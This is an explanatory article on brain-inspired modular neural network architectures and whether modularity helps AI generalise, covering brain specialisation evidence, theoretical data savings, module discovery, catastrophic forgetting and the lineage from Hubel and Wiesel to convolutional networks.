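# Brain-inspired modular architectures and human-like generalisation in AI

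## Modules in the brain, single networks in AI, and what generalisation means

Brain-inspired modular architectures are AI systems built from parts with separate jobs, roughly as the human brain divides its work. One part might handle vision while another predicts what will happen next. Most of the best-known AI systems instead use one very large network that learns everything together, and no designer assigns jobs to its parts. Advocates of modular architectures expect them to generalise better, meaning to cope better with situations that their training did not cover. People generalise well and have divided brains, but it is much less obvious that the division explains the ability, or that a machine with the same division would gain it.

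### Neural networks and how they learn

An artificial neural network is a web of simple calculating units. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). A modern unit responds more gradually. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple curve. The result goes on to other units, usually in the next of many layers. The weights start out random and come to hold what the network learns. A large network has billions of them.

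Training changes the weights. The designer first chooses a loss function, a formula that turns the network's mistakes into a single number. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, describe the usual routine: the computer takes the training data in small batches and updates the weights after each one. For every batch it works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

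$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. One measure of error at the output can correct every weight in this way, back to the first layer. Engineers call this end-to-end training.

A monolithic network is a single network that learns end to end and has no built-in division by function. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it as "one tightly coupled structure". *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 as an example. Such a network still has layers, and engineers usually build it by stacking the same block many times, but they don't decide in advance that one block will do grammar and another arithmetic.

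### What counts as a module

Sun and Guyon found no definition of modularity that every field accepts, but some properties recur in their survey, namely limited interaction between parts, specialisation, and the ability to reuse, recombine or replace a part. The working definition here keeps the first two, so a module is a part of a system that does a distinct job and has limited connections to the rest. Stacked copies of a block count as modules only if they do different work.

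The "limited connections" half of the definition has a standard measure, which Amer and Maul take from the physicist Mark Newman. Treat the network as points joined by lines, and sort the points into groups. Then compare the number of lines that fall inside groups with the number that chance would put there:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{ij} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta_{g_i g_j}$$

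$A_{ij}$ is 1 if a line joins points $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the number of lines at point $i$, $m$ is the total number of lines, and $\delta$ is 1 when both points belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. For example, two triangles joined by a single line have seven lines in all. Grouping the points by triangle gives $Q = 6/7 - 1/2$, or about 0.36, while the trivial grouping, with all six points together, gives exactly 0. $Q$ measures only wiring, so a tight cluster with a high score may have no function of its own, and evidence about function has to come from elsewhere.

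Modularity can be built in, meaning the designer divides the network before training, or emergent, meaning specialised parts form during training without a predefined division. Emergent modularity is one reason researchers dispute whether designers need to build in structure at all.

Building modules into a learner is one way to give it an inductive bias, an assumption that makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one because different rules can fit the same data. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 fit both "double each time", which gives 16 next, and "add 2, then 4, then 6", which gives 14, so the learner's bias determines which it predicts. Amer and Maul cite a 1994 argument by Happel and Murre that modular structure helps in this way by ruling out undesirable solutions before the search begins.

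The most famous success of brain-inspired design is the convolutional network, which processes images by sliding the same small filters across the whole picture, so it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Engineers borrowed its small receptive fields and hierarchy of features from the visual cortex but left out much of the brain's division into separate areas and pathways. Advocates of modules therefore have to explain why it succeeded without them.

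Modules also have drawbacks. Amer and Maul note that modular networks have more settings to tune, such as the number of modules and how they connect, and that someone has to divide the problem sensibly even though the problems given to neural networks are usually poorly understood.

### How the brain divides its work

Five regions supply most of the models for modular AI.

The visual cortex, at the back of the head, processes sight in stages. Early areas map the visual field, and later patches respond to particular things, such as faces. Damage to the early areas causes predictable losses in the field of view (*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*).

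The anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's lower side, appears to combine what a person knows about a thing, whether a word or a picture brings it to mind.

The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps the current goal active and biases other regions towards it. Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, illustrate this with the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word RED in green ink and has to name the ink colour.

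The cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain, keeps movement smooth. According to *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, the leading hypothesis is that it predicts movement using internal models of the body and its surroundings.

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, on the left side in most people, that interprets and produces sentences. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) report in *The language network as a natural kind* that it responds to speech, writing and signing.

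Two kinds of evidence support this map. The older kind comes from lesions, or local damage from a stroke, injury or disease. If a person loses one ability and keeps the rest, the damaged tissue was probably necessary for the lost one. People with damage mainly to the language areas lose language, but Fedorenko and colleagues report that they keep mathematics, general reasoning and the ability to work out what others are thinking.

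Semantic dementia, a disease that wastes the anterior temporal lobe, erodes knowledge of objects. In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) collected drawings that 19 patients made when they heard an object's name. One patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but from a year later drew it with four legs and a squarish body, like a generic animal. Patients make the same kind of errors when they name pictures, so the loss is in this knowledge and not in drawing or speech.

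However, a lesion rarely covers exactly one brain region, as Kanwisher (2010) notes in *Functional specificity in the human brain*. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely by tracking blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Kanwisher's laboratory used it to identify areas that respond selectively to faces, places and bodies. Each area responds about twice as strongly to its preferred category as to anything else, and each appears in virtually every healthy person. A scan shows only that a region is active during a task, not that it is necessary for the task, so the case for a specialised region is strongest where scans and lesions agree.

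Finer measurement has also settled a decades-old argument over whether Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, serves language or general mental effort. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, scanned 40 people and analysed each brain separately. They found one patch that responded to sentences and little else, next to patches whose activity rose with the difficulty of every task, from arithmetic to spatial memory. The brain evidently has both general-purpose and specialised regions.

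### How sharp the divisions are

Neuroscientists agree that the brain is not uniform but disagree about how strictly it separates its functions. Kanwisher treats specialisation as a matter of degree. The border between the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, is sharp, but she sees no reason to expect equally sharp borders everywhere.

The language network has drawn the most direct challenge. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, argue that the evidence for it is circular, because researchers pick out the regions that respond to language and then test those same regions for selectivity. They add that averaging over many signals hides language processing elsewhere in the brain. The circularity objection looks weaker, because Fedorenko and colleagues use separate portions of the data to find the regions and to measure their responses. According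 to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*, Stanford linguist Cory Shain also worked with Fedorenko on 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people and located the network in each person even after discarding every scan that involved a language task. This evidence doesn't answer the averaging objection, because a coherent network can exist while regions outside it also contribute to language.

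In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against one-to-one maps between brain areas and functions. They think most areas take part in several kinds of thinking and different systems can support the same function, as when people regain language after a brain injury. They still expect clear specialisation in basic sensory processes and fast automatic reactions.

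Recordings from single neurons in mice are consistent with a brain that is specialised in some respects but not others. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice that turned a wheel to move an image on a screen. Signals about the image appeared in a limited set of regions, whereas signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Crochet (2026), in *Redefining borders in the sensorimotor cortex*, describes a survey of more than 39,000 mouse neurons. Response properties changed sharply at the borders between areas, but each type of neuron occurred on both sides.

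Researchers sometimes disagree about what a brain region does. *Cerebellar syndromes* describes a consensus that cerebellar damage disrupts a forward model, which predicts the effects of a command to the muscles. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* rejects this and argues that timing and error correction explain the same symptoms. An engineer who builds a sealed prediction module and calls it a cerebellum is therefore copying one contested theory, and the module is more neatly separated from the rest of the system than the cerebellum is from the rest of the brain.

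### Four kinds of generalisation

"Generalisation" covers several abilities, and a system can have one without the others. The least demanding is handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when a child who has met a dozen dogs recognises a new puppy as a dog. Any useful neural network does this to some extent, since the new examples resemble its training data. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder. It means performing well on inputs or tasks that differ systematically from the training data, and it includes the next three kinds.

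Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that the learner met separately. For example, people can understand "put the umbrella in the oven" without practice. They can do something similar with invented words. In "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves", an example from Fedorenko and colleagues, readers can tell that the blork was doing the clooding. The brain's language network responds more strongly to such sentences than to lists of nonsense words.

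A new task requires more than a new arrangement of familiar parts. A pianist who takes up the church organ has to learn the pedals, but already reads music and has trained fingers, and so needs far fewer lessons than a beginner. In other cases the task stays the same but the conditions change, as when a commuter driving the usual route after heavy snow soon learns to brake earlier. The cerebellum seems to matter for such adjustments. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* reports that people with cerebellar damage cannot effectively adapt their movements to new predictable demands. Findings like this encourage designers to look for a part of the brain behind each kind of flexibility.

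In all four cases people can learn from few examples because they reuse what they already know. This complicates comparisons with machines, because the child who learns "giraffe" from one picture has spent years looking at animals, while a network with random weights has had no training. Human transfer also has limits, and the organist's first attempts at the pedals are usually poor.

### The claim and how to test it

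The field's central claim is that an artificial system divided into brain-like modules can transfer what it has learned to new combinations, new tasks and changed conditions, as humans do. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) starts from the premise that the brain is worth copying because it remains unmatched in robustness, adaptability and efficiency.

The brain's modularity does not establish that modular AI would generalise in a more human-like way. Brains differ from artificial networks in many other ways, including having a body and a long childhood. Brain modules may not have arisen to provide flexibility. Amer and Maul report a hypothesis that the need to limit wiring while moving information efficiently was enough to make brains modular. If so, a machine without that limit on wiring might gain little from the same layout. There are formal reasons to think it would gain something,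 but they also need testing.

A test of modules can have three outcomes. The modules may outperform a monolithic network of the same size. They may add something useful to a large general model without replacing it. Or they may add nothing, and any gain may come from something else in the system, such as extra computation. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* takes the second position, granting that end-to-end models perform remarkably well but criticising their opaque inner workings.

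Telling these outcomes apart requires a matched baseline, a comparison system that has the same data, number of parameters (adjustable weights) and amount of computation, and lacks only the feature under test. Without one, a modular system may perform better because it is bigger or because its designers spent longer tuning it. Exact matching can be difficult because a system that switches on only some of its modules for each input does less computation than a monolithic network with the same number of weights. Researchers therefore have to report both the number of parameters and the amount of computation.

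*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares a network with separate channels to a fully connected network and a "bottleneck" network on a problem composed of simpler functions. The modular network learned the component functions and generalised far outside its training data, while the other two still showed sizeable gaps. The bottleneck network's result makes it less likely that a narrow passage alone explains the gain. However, the modular network's channels matched the structure of the problem, and the parts of real problems are seldom known in advance.

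Ablation means removing or replacing one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Like evidence from brain lesions, the results can mislead researchers about whether the part was necessary. Adults with extensive damage to the language areas often have lasting trouble with language, but Fedorenko and colleagues report that after damage to the left hemisphere early in childhood, a language network can develop on the right with no discernible effect on behaviour. Similarly, deleting a module from a trained AI system shows only that the system had come to rely on it. To learn whether the system ever needed the module, researchers have to train it again from the start without it, or with an ordinary network of equal size in its place.

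Each design needs several training runs because random starting weights and random data order give identical designs different scores. If a design's scores vary by five points from run to run, a three-point lead in a single run may be luck.

The test tasks must also differ from the training tasks in a way the researchers can state. A high score on new examples of the same kind shows only the weakest form of generalisation, which monolithic networks already have. To test whether a system can handle new combinations, researchers must keep those combinations out of training but include each of their parts. Otherwise the system might fail only because it had never seen one of the parts, or succeed because it had memorised the combination.

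## Why dividing a network into modules could help it generalise

Two arguments suggest that modules help a learner generalise. First, a learner that starts with the right division into parts has far fewer possibilities to rule out, so it should need less data. Second, modules may reduce interference, the damage that learning one task does to what a network learned before. Both arguments depend on the modules matching the way the task divides.

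### How much data a division can save

Suppose a shop sells computers with six parts (a screen, a processor and so on) and offers ten options for each part, so there are $10^6$ possible machines. A learner has to predict the price of any of them. If it assumes nothing about how the prices relate to one another, it has to learn each price separately, and knowing 999,999 of them would not help it predict the last.

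Now suppose the learner assumes that the price is a sum of six separate part prices:

$$y = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_6(x_6)$$

Each function $g_i$ has ten values, which makes 60 unknown numbers. Five are redundant, because adding £10 to every screen and taking £10 off every keyboard leaves all the totals unchanged. That leaves 55, or $6 \times 9 + 1$. To find them, the learner records the prices of one base machine and the 54 machines that differ from it in a single part. If the base machine costs £500, a better screen adds £80 and a faster processor adds £120, then a machine with both should cost £700, though the learner has never seen one. These 55 prices determine the other 999,945. If the machines were chosen at random or the prices were noisy, the learner would need somewhat more prices.

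A network gets the same assumption built in if it has six modules, each connected to one input, and adds up their outputs.

The saving shrinks when parts interact. Suppose the shop discounts some screens when the customer also buys certain graphics cards. There are $9 \times 9 = 81$ pairs in which both parts differ from the base machine, and each needs its own observation, so the total rises from 55 to 136. If any two parts could interact, the total would be 1,270. Allowing interactions among three parts, then four, and so on up to six gives

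$$\sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{6}{k} 9^k = (1+9)^6 = 10^6$$

which is the full table again. A modular design therefore saves data exactly to the extent that it rules out interactions, and it is safe only if those interactions are really absent.

### What ordinary networks already do

The million-entry table is the worst case. No ordinary neural network treats every combination as unrelated to the others, so a fair comparison has to measure how much of the additive pattern a monolithic network learns on its own.

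In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analyse kernel models, a simplified stand-in for neural networks in which the internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the final weighted sum. They assume that the model represents two inputs as more similar the more components they share. For inputs with two components, they prove that the model's answer to any unseen pair is the sum of one value for each component, even though the model was not designed to be additive.

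The model still gets the sums wrong, because during training it also attaches some value to each particular pair. That value is missing when a new pair comes along, so the prediction comes out too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In one family of addition tasks the model's answer equals the true sum multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

Here $p$ is the number of values that the training set pairs with everything, and $S$, at most one half, measures how strongly the model represents single components as opposed to whole pairs. With $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, $m$ is two thirds, so the model outputs 4 when the true sum is 6. With $p = 4$ it would output about 5.3. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep image networks that learned to add the values of handwritten digits or photographed objects.

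The networks also took shortcuts in another task, where a context cue determined which of two features decided the answer. In the hardest version, the cue alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the networks scored worse than chance on the combinations held back for testing.

Larger networks and broader training can overcome some of these failures. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of tasks by combining a few components from a pool, so the number of possible tasks grew exponentially. They gave a plain fully connected network a description of each task and kept some combinations out of training. With a pool of 16 components and up to three in each task, the network explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct answers on the held-out tasks. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than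 the total number of tasks. They also proved that a plain network can represent such a family with a number of neurons proportional to the number of components, whereas memorising every task takes exponentially many. They did not prove that training will always find the compact solution.

The choice of training tasks mattered as much as the network. Performance dropped when some component was missing from the training tasks or appeared only rarely. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly concluded in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that the diversity of the data, rather than its volume, drives compositional generalisation in vision.

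Networks can therefore learn to handle new combinations without built-in modules. The better argument for modules is that they let a network do this with less data, and Redhardt and colleagues agree that architecture matters for this. In their experiments, transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, made better use of additional training tasks than plain networks did.

### The saving in theory and in experiments

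*Towards More Generalizable Neural Networks via Modularity*, an MIT thesis (Boopathy, 2022), measures how hard a task is to generalise on by how much information a learner's inductive biases must supply. It finds that this depends crucially on the number of dimensions along which the learner must generalise, and presents modularity as a powerful bias for reducing the difficulty.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this idea mathematically. It treats a network as a linear function of its weights, a common simplification that still predicts much of how real networks generalise. Let $m$ be the number of independent ways in which the input can vary. A monolithic network has to give the right output throughout an $m$-dimensional space, and the number of free quantities it must determine grows roughly as $\Omega^{2m}$. Fitting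 the theory to real networks gave $\Omega = 1.57$, so each additional dimension multiplies that number by about 2.5. The amount of training data needed also grows exponentially with $m$.

Each of the $K$ modules in their network receives only a small summary of the input, and the network adds up the modules' outputs and rescales the total:

$$f(x) = \frac{f_1(U_1 x) + f_2(U_2 x) + \dots + f_K(U_K x)}{\sqrt{K}}$$

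The matrix $U_j$ reduces the $m$ input dimensions to a smaller number $b$, and $f_j$ is an ordinary network applied to the result. The theory assumes that the true task also has this form. The exponent then contains $b$ instead of $m$, and once there are more training values than parameters, the expected error on new data no longer depends on $m$.

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the amount of data a modular network needs is independent of the task's dimension. This is slightly too strong, because their proof also requires more than $mb$ parameters. A wider input therefore needs a larger model and, in the regime where the result holds, proportionally more data. Proportional growth is still a very large improvement on exponential growth.

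The experiments were less clear-cut. In one, the target was a sum of wavy functions in two to nine dimensions, each depending on a single direction in the input. The monolithic network beat a modular network that had the right form but was trained in the ordinary way. Gradient descent had trouble aligning the modules with the right directions.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before the main training. They reasoned that fitting the data along wrong directions takes large weights, so the step searches for directions along which a simple model can fit the data with small weights. With this step, the modular network needed the least data and did nearly as well as a network that was given the true directions from the start. On a harder variant with five modules, the average test error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the modular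 network with the added step.

In another experiment, several small photographs were joined into one input and the network had to classify the object in each, with chance accuracy at 10%. When there were six photographs and the test used combinations of classes absent from training, the monolithic network classified 42.6% of the objects correctly, the ordinary modular network 45.3% and the one with the additional step 49.9%.

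The monolithic network was not a matched baseline. Going by the published layer sizes, its first layer had about 9 million weights for six photographs, while the first layers of the 32 modules had about 300 million in total. The modules also shared all their weights after the first layer, which suits a task that repeats the same job six times. Some of the gain may come from size or from this sharing. In the fairer comparison, between the two modular networks, the additional step raised the score by almost five points. That advantage disappeared when the researchers added heavy noise to the training images. Both modular networks then scored 34.7%, against 31.8% for the monolithic one. In practice, the amount of data needed still grew with the number of dimensions, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

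### The cost of discovering the modules

If a designer does not know how a task divides, the network may be able to find the division during training. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (December 2025), Qian, Liang and Fiete worked out when this happens and how much data it takes.

The basic task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a random curve that depended on one input. A fully connected network can solve the task by keeping the four signals apart, or by mixing them in early layers and unmixing them later. There are far more mixed solutions, and ordinary training finds one of those.

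Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the activity of each unit. When the amount of noise was the same for every unit, the signals stayed mixed. When the noise grew with the unit's activity, the network sorted itself into four separate channels. Brain cells often behave in this second way: their firing varies more when they fire faster, roughly as in a Poisson process, the standard model of random events. Mixing is costly under such noise because a unit that carries an irrelevant signal relies on later units to cancel it, and the noise spoils the cancellation. Constant noise has the same effect as an ordinary penalty on large weights, and this penalty is no higher for mixed signals than for separate ones. More noise produced cleaner modules but also larger errors, so the researchers replaced it with a penalty in the loss function:

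$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} \left(W_{\ell,ij}\right)^2 \left(h_{\ell,j}\right)^2$$

The penalty multiplies the square of each weight $W_{\ell,ij}$ by the square of the activity $h_{\ell,j}$ of the unit that feeds it. It produced the same four channels without any noise. When the task required the network to blend two of the inputs before applying the curves, the network blended them in the first layer and kept four channels in the later layers.

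When the researchers next varied the number of inputs, $D$, the number of training examples needed for the modules to appear grew exponentially with $D$. They explain that a learner can tell that an output doesn't depend on an input only by comparing nearby examples in which that input differs. If "nearby" means a tenth of each input's range, six inputs give $10^6$ neighbourhoods to fill, as many as the computer shop's table has entries. Discovering the modules from scratch therefore takes as much data as they were supposed to save.

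Starting with the modules in place avoids this problem. In the comparison described earlier, a network with separate channels beat a fully connected one. One of the tasks was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs. The training points came from the two quarters of a disc where both inputs had the same sign, and the test points came from the other two quarters. Each channel learned to square its input, which is the correct component of the function, and the modular network's error was almost the same on the training and test points. Every value of each input had occurred in training, so the test covered only new combinations of familiar values.

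However, in two or three of 20 runs the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training quarters equally well but was badly wrong elsewhere. The study's averages for different amounts of training data leave out the five best and five worst runs, which hides these failures.

Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution did the difficult work of finding the brain's modules. Many circuits form before birth or soon after and keep much the same layout for life, so each individual would start with these modules in place. The simulations are consistent with this account but do not test it.

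### Which tasks a learner has to see

A learner can also discover modules by practising many tasks that share them. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied this with a "teacher" network that creates each task by adding together a few sets of weights from a pool. A "student" network sees examples of each task but not the recipe. They proved that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every other combination, provided that three conditions hold:

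- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks link all the modules together, so no group of modules appears only in its own company.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The number of training tasks needed then grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of combinations grows exponentially.

The linking condition is the least obvious. Schug and colleagues illustrate it with six modules and training tasks that combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. The student has trained on every module but will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. The order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so the student can learn one order for modules 1 to 3 and another for modules 4 to 6. Adding weights from the two groups then combines units that do not correspond. One more kind of training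 task, combining 3 with 4, solves the problem by forcing a common order.

Experiments with limited data supported the theory. The modular students were hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network. They solved combinations of modules held out of training, while two monolithic designs, ANIL and MAML, did not. ANIL keeps the same features for all tasks and learns a new output layer for each. MAML learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. When one module was missing from the training tasks, the hypernetworks did worse than either monolithic design, so their advantage evidently came from exploiting the structure of the tasks. They also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had.

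A student somewhat larger than its teacher learned more easily, but one with more than eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules recovered the teacher's modules less well when the tasks were discrete combinations of them. A student with a spare module for every training task can memorise each task.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach such a solution. The comparison with ANIL and MAML is also weak evidence about monolithic networks in general, since Redhardt and colleagues later got plain networks to generalise on the same kind of task by scaling up. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning in language models, and examines separately whether training can recover reusable skills and whether those skills will combine correctly on new problems.

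### Interference between tasks

Modules might also protect what a network has already learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on one set of addition facts and then on another, and the second round of training erased what the network had learned from the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Gradient descent makes it easy to see why. Suppose a network has learned task A and now takes a training step on task B, which changes its weights by $-\eta \nabla L_B$. The loss on task A then changes by approximately

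$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on task A rises. If the tasks use entirely separate modules, no weight affects both losses, so the dot product is zero and the loss on task A doesn't change.

The same formula shows a drawback of separation. When the gradients point in similar directions, practice on task B improves task A, and separate modules lose this benefit. The ideal system would share modules where tasks have something in common and separate them where tasks conflict. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) describes networks of this sort, in which each module solves one subproblem, such as detecting dogs, and the network handles a new task by chaining existing modules together. *Modular meta-learning* (2018) presents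 the same idea as a promising way to add knowledge without losing old concepts, but only as an expectation for future work.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tested the idea in 2015 with simulated evolution. Simulated animals had to learn during their lives which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous, and the available foods alternated between summer and winter. An animal did well if it learned the winter foods without forgetting the summer ones. In some populations selection depended only on performance, while in others it also penalised each neural connection. The penalty produced more modular networks, which learned new foods faster and remembered old ones better. But it also made the networks sparser, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from modularity itself. The experiment also used only tiny networks.

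The brain may have a different solution, which is to divide memory between two regions that learn at different speeds. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed this theory, called complementary learning systems, in 1995. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records single experiences quickly and gives each its own pattern of activity, so that they seldom overwrite one another. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent memories during rest and sleep, and the neocortex absorbs them a little at a time, mixed with older knowledge. McClelland and colleagues illustrated the danger of faster learning with a network trained on facts about birds and fish. When they trained it intensively on the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly, it made more errors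 about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the other examples, the network learned it more slowly and made few new errors about the others.

A monolithic network trained on all its tasks in shuffled order does not forget early tasks in the same way, because each batch contains a mix of tasks. Interference is therefore a stronger argument for modules in systems that must keep learning after their original training data are gone.

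### When the task does not divide

Both arguments assume that the task has separate parts and that the modules match them. In the computer shop, a learner with separate modules for screens and graphics cards will predict £700 for a machine that costs £650 after a bundle discount. More data will not help, because no set of separate part prices can account for the discount.

Some simple tasks have no additive solution at all. Suppose a learner sees two items and must answer 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 if they do not. If the answer were a sum $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, then for any items A and B

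$$y(A,A) + y(B,B) = y(A,B) + y(B,A)$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If A and B belong to different groups, the left side should be 2 and the right side 0. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that this rules out more than deliberately modular designs. Their kernel models can memorise any set of pairs, but they cannot use "A matches B" and "B matches C" to work out that A matches C.

A less rigid design sends each input through its own module and passes the results to fully connected layers, which can represent interactions. Qian and colleagues tried this on their four-curve task. Modules at least two layers deep learned the individual curves, even though the shared layers could have learned them instead. This way, the designer only has to be right about which inputs to process separately at first. But the shared layers are an ordinary network, so they need examples of any interaction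 they are to learn.

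## Layered vision modelled on the visual cortex

Designers have borrowed from the brain most successfully in vision. They copied a plan from the visual cortex in which layers that detect patterns alternate with layers that discard the patterns' exact positions. This plan builds in the assumption that an image consists of local parts and that a part means the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers have since added more of the brain's structure to these networks, including fixed filters modelled on early vision and feedback from higher areas. Meanwhile, networks with less of that structure have become very good at recognising distorted images.

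### From simple cells to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats while showing them spots, bars and edges. Many neurons responded best to a bar at one particular angle. Some of these, which Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells, responded only when the bar lay in one exact place. Complex cells also preferred one angle but kept responding as the bar moved around a small region. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962 that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions, so it responds whenever any of them does. They also found that cells with the same preferred angle sit in vertical columns. The next section describes designs that treat these columns as complete learning units.

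Kunihiko Fukushima built this scheme into an artificial network, the Neocognitron, in 1980. Its layers alternate between S-cells, which detect patterns, and C-cells, which tolerate small shifts in a pattern's position. All the S-cells in a group apply the same weights at different positions, so the network can recognise a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one place. The Neocognitron learned without labelled examples. The S-cell that responded most strongly to an input strengthened its active connections, and the rest of its group received the same change.

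In 1999 Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published HMAX, a model of how the brain recognises objects. They wanted to explain neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area in monkeys, that respond to one object despite changes in its size and position. HMAX repeats two operations. The first slides a template $w$ across the layer below, $x$, and scores the match at each position $p$. The second keeps only the highest score within a group of positions $P$:

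$$s(p) = \sum_u w(u)\, x(p+u), \qquad c = \max_{p \in P} s(p)$$

Higher layers of HMAX use a bell-shaped curve, $s = \exp(-\beta \lVert x - w \rVert^2)$, to score how well the input $x$ matches the template $w$. The score peaks when the two are equal.

A strip of seven pixels shows how tolerance to position arises. Each pixel is dark (0) or bright (1). The template has two weights, −1 and 1, so it scores 1 wherever a dark pixel comes just before a bright one. Sliding it along the strip produces six scores. Two further units each take the maximum of three neighbouring scores.

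| Strip | Match scores | Maxima |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0, 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1, 0 0 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0, 1 0 0 | 0, 1 |

Moving the edge by one pixel, from the top row to the middle one, changes the match scores but not the maxima. Moving it another pixel puts it in the other group, which changes the maxima. A later layer that takes the maximum of both groups gives 1 for all three strips. Tolerance to shifts in position therefore grows with each repetition, while the templates in between detect larger and more complicated patterns.

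Riesenhuber and Poggio preferred the maximum to a sum because it handles clutter better. Suppose one group of scores is 1, 0, 0, from a single sharp edge, and another is 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, from three faint smudges. Both add up to 1, but their maxima are 1 and 0.4, so only the maximum separates the edge from the smudges. However, taking the maximum discards the edge's position within the group.

Convolutional networks use the same matching step, called convolution. Many also take maxima, though some instead shrink the image by sliding the template in larger steps. They differ from HMAX mainly in how they are trained. Yann LeCun and colleagues showed in 1989 that gradient descent could learn the templates from labelled images of handwritten digits, using a single loss to adjust the templates in every layer. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the annual competition on ImageNet, a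 large collection of labelled photographs, and started the current wave of deep learning.

Sharing templates also reduces the number of weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 greyscale image needs 40,000 weights, whereas a 5-by-5 template needs 25 and is reused across the whole image. But sliding a template builds in tolerance only to changes in position, so a network has to learn from its training images how to handle rotated objects or unusual lighting.

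### Why depth should help

Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for stacking such layers in a review published in 2017. They considered functions that build up a result from small local steps, for example

$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\, h_2(x_3,x_4)),\; h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\, h_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

Each $h$ combines only two numbers, much as an edge detector combines nearby pixels and a later unit combines nearby edges. Unlike the additive prices in the computer shop, this form lets all eight inputs interact, though distant inputs do so only through the summaries that lower steps pass up.

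A shallow network, with a single hidden layer, has to fit all eight inputs at once. To approximate any function of $n$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of units that grows in the worst case as

$$N_{\text{shallow}} \sim \varepsilon^{-n/m}$$

where $m$ measures how smooth the function is. A deep network wired like the formula for $f$ can give each $h$ its own small group of units. Each group handles two inputs, and there are $n-1$ groups, so

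$$N_{\text{deep}} \sim (n-1)\, \varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

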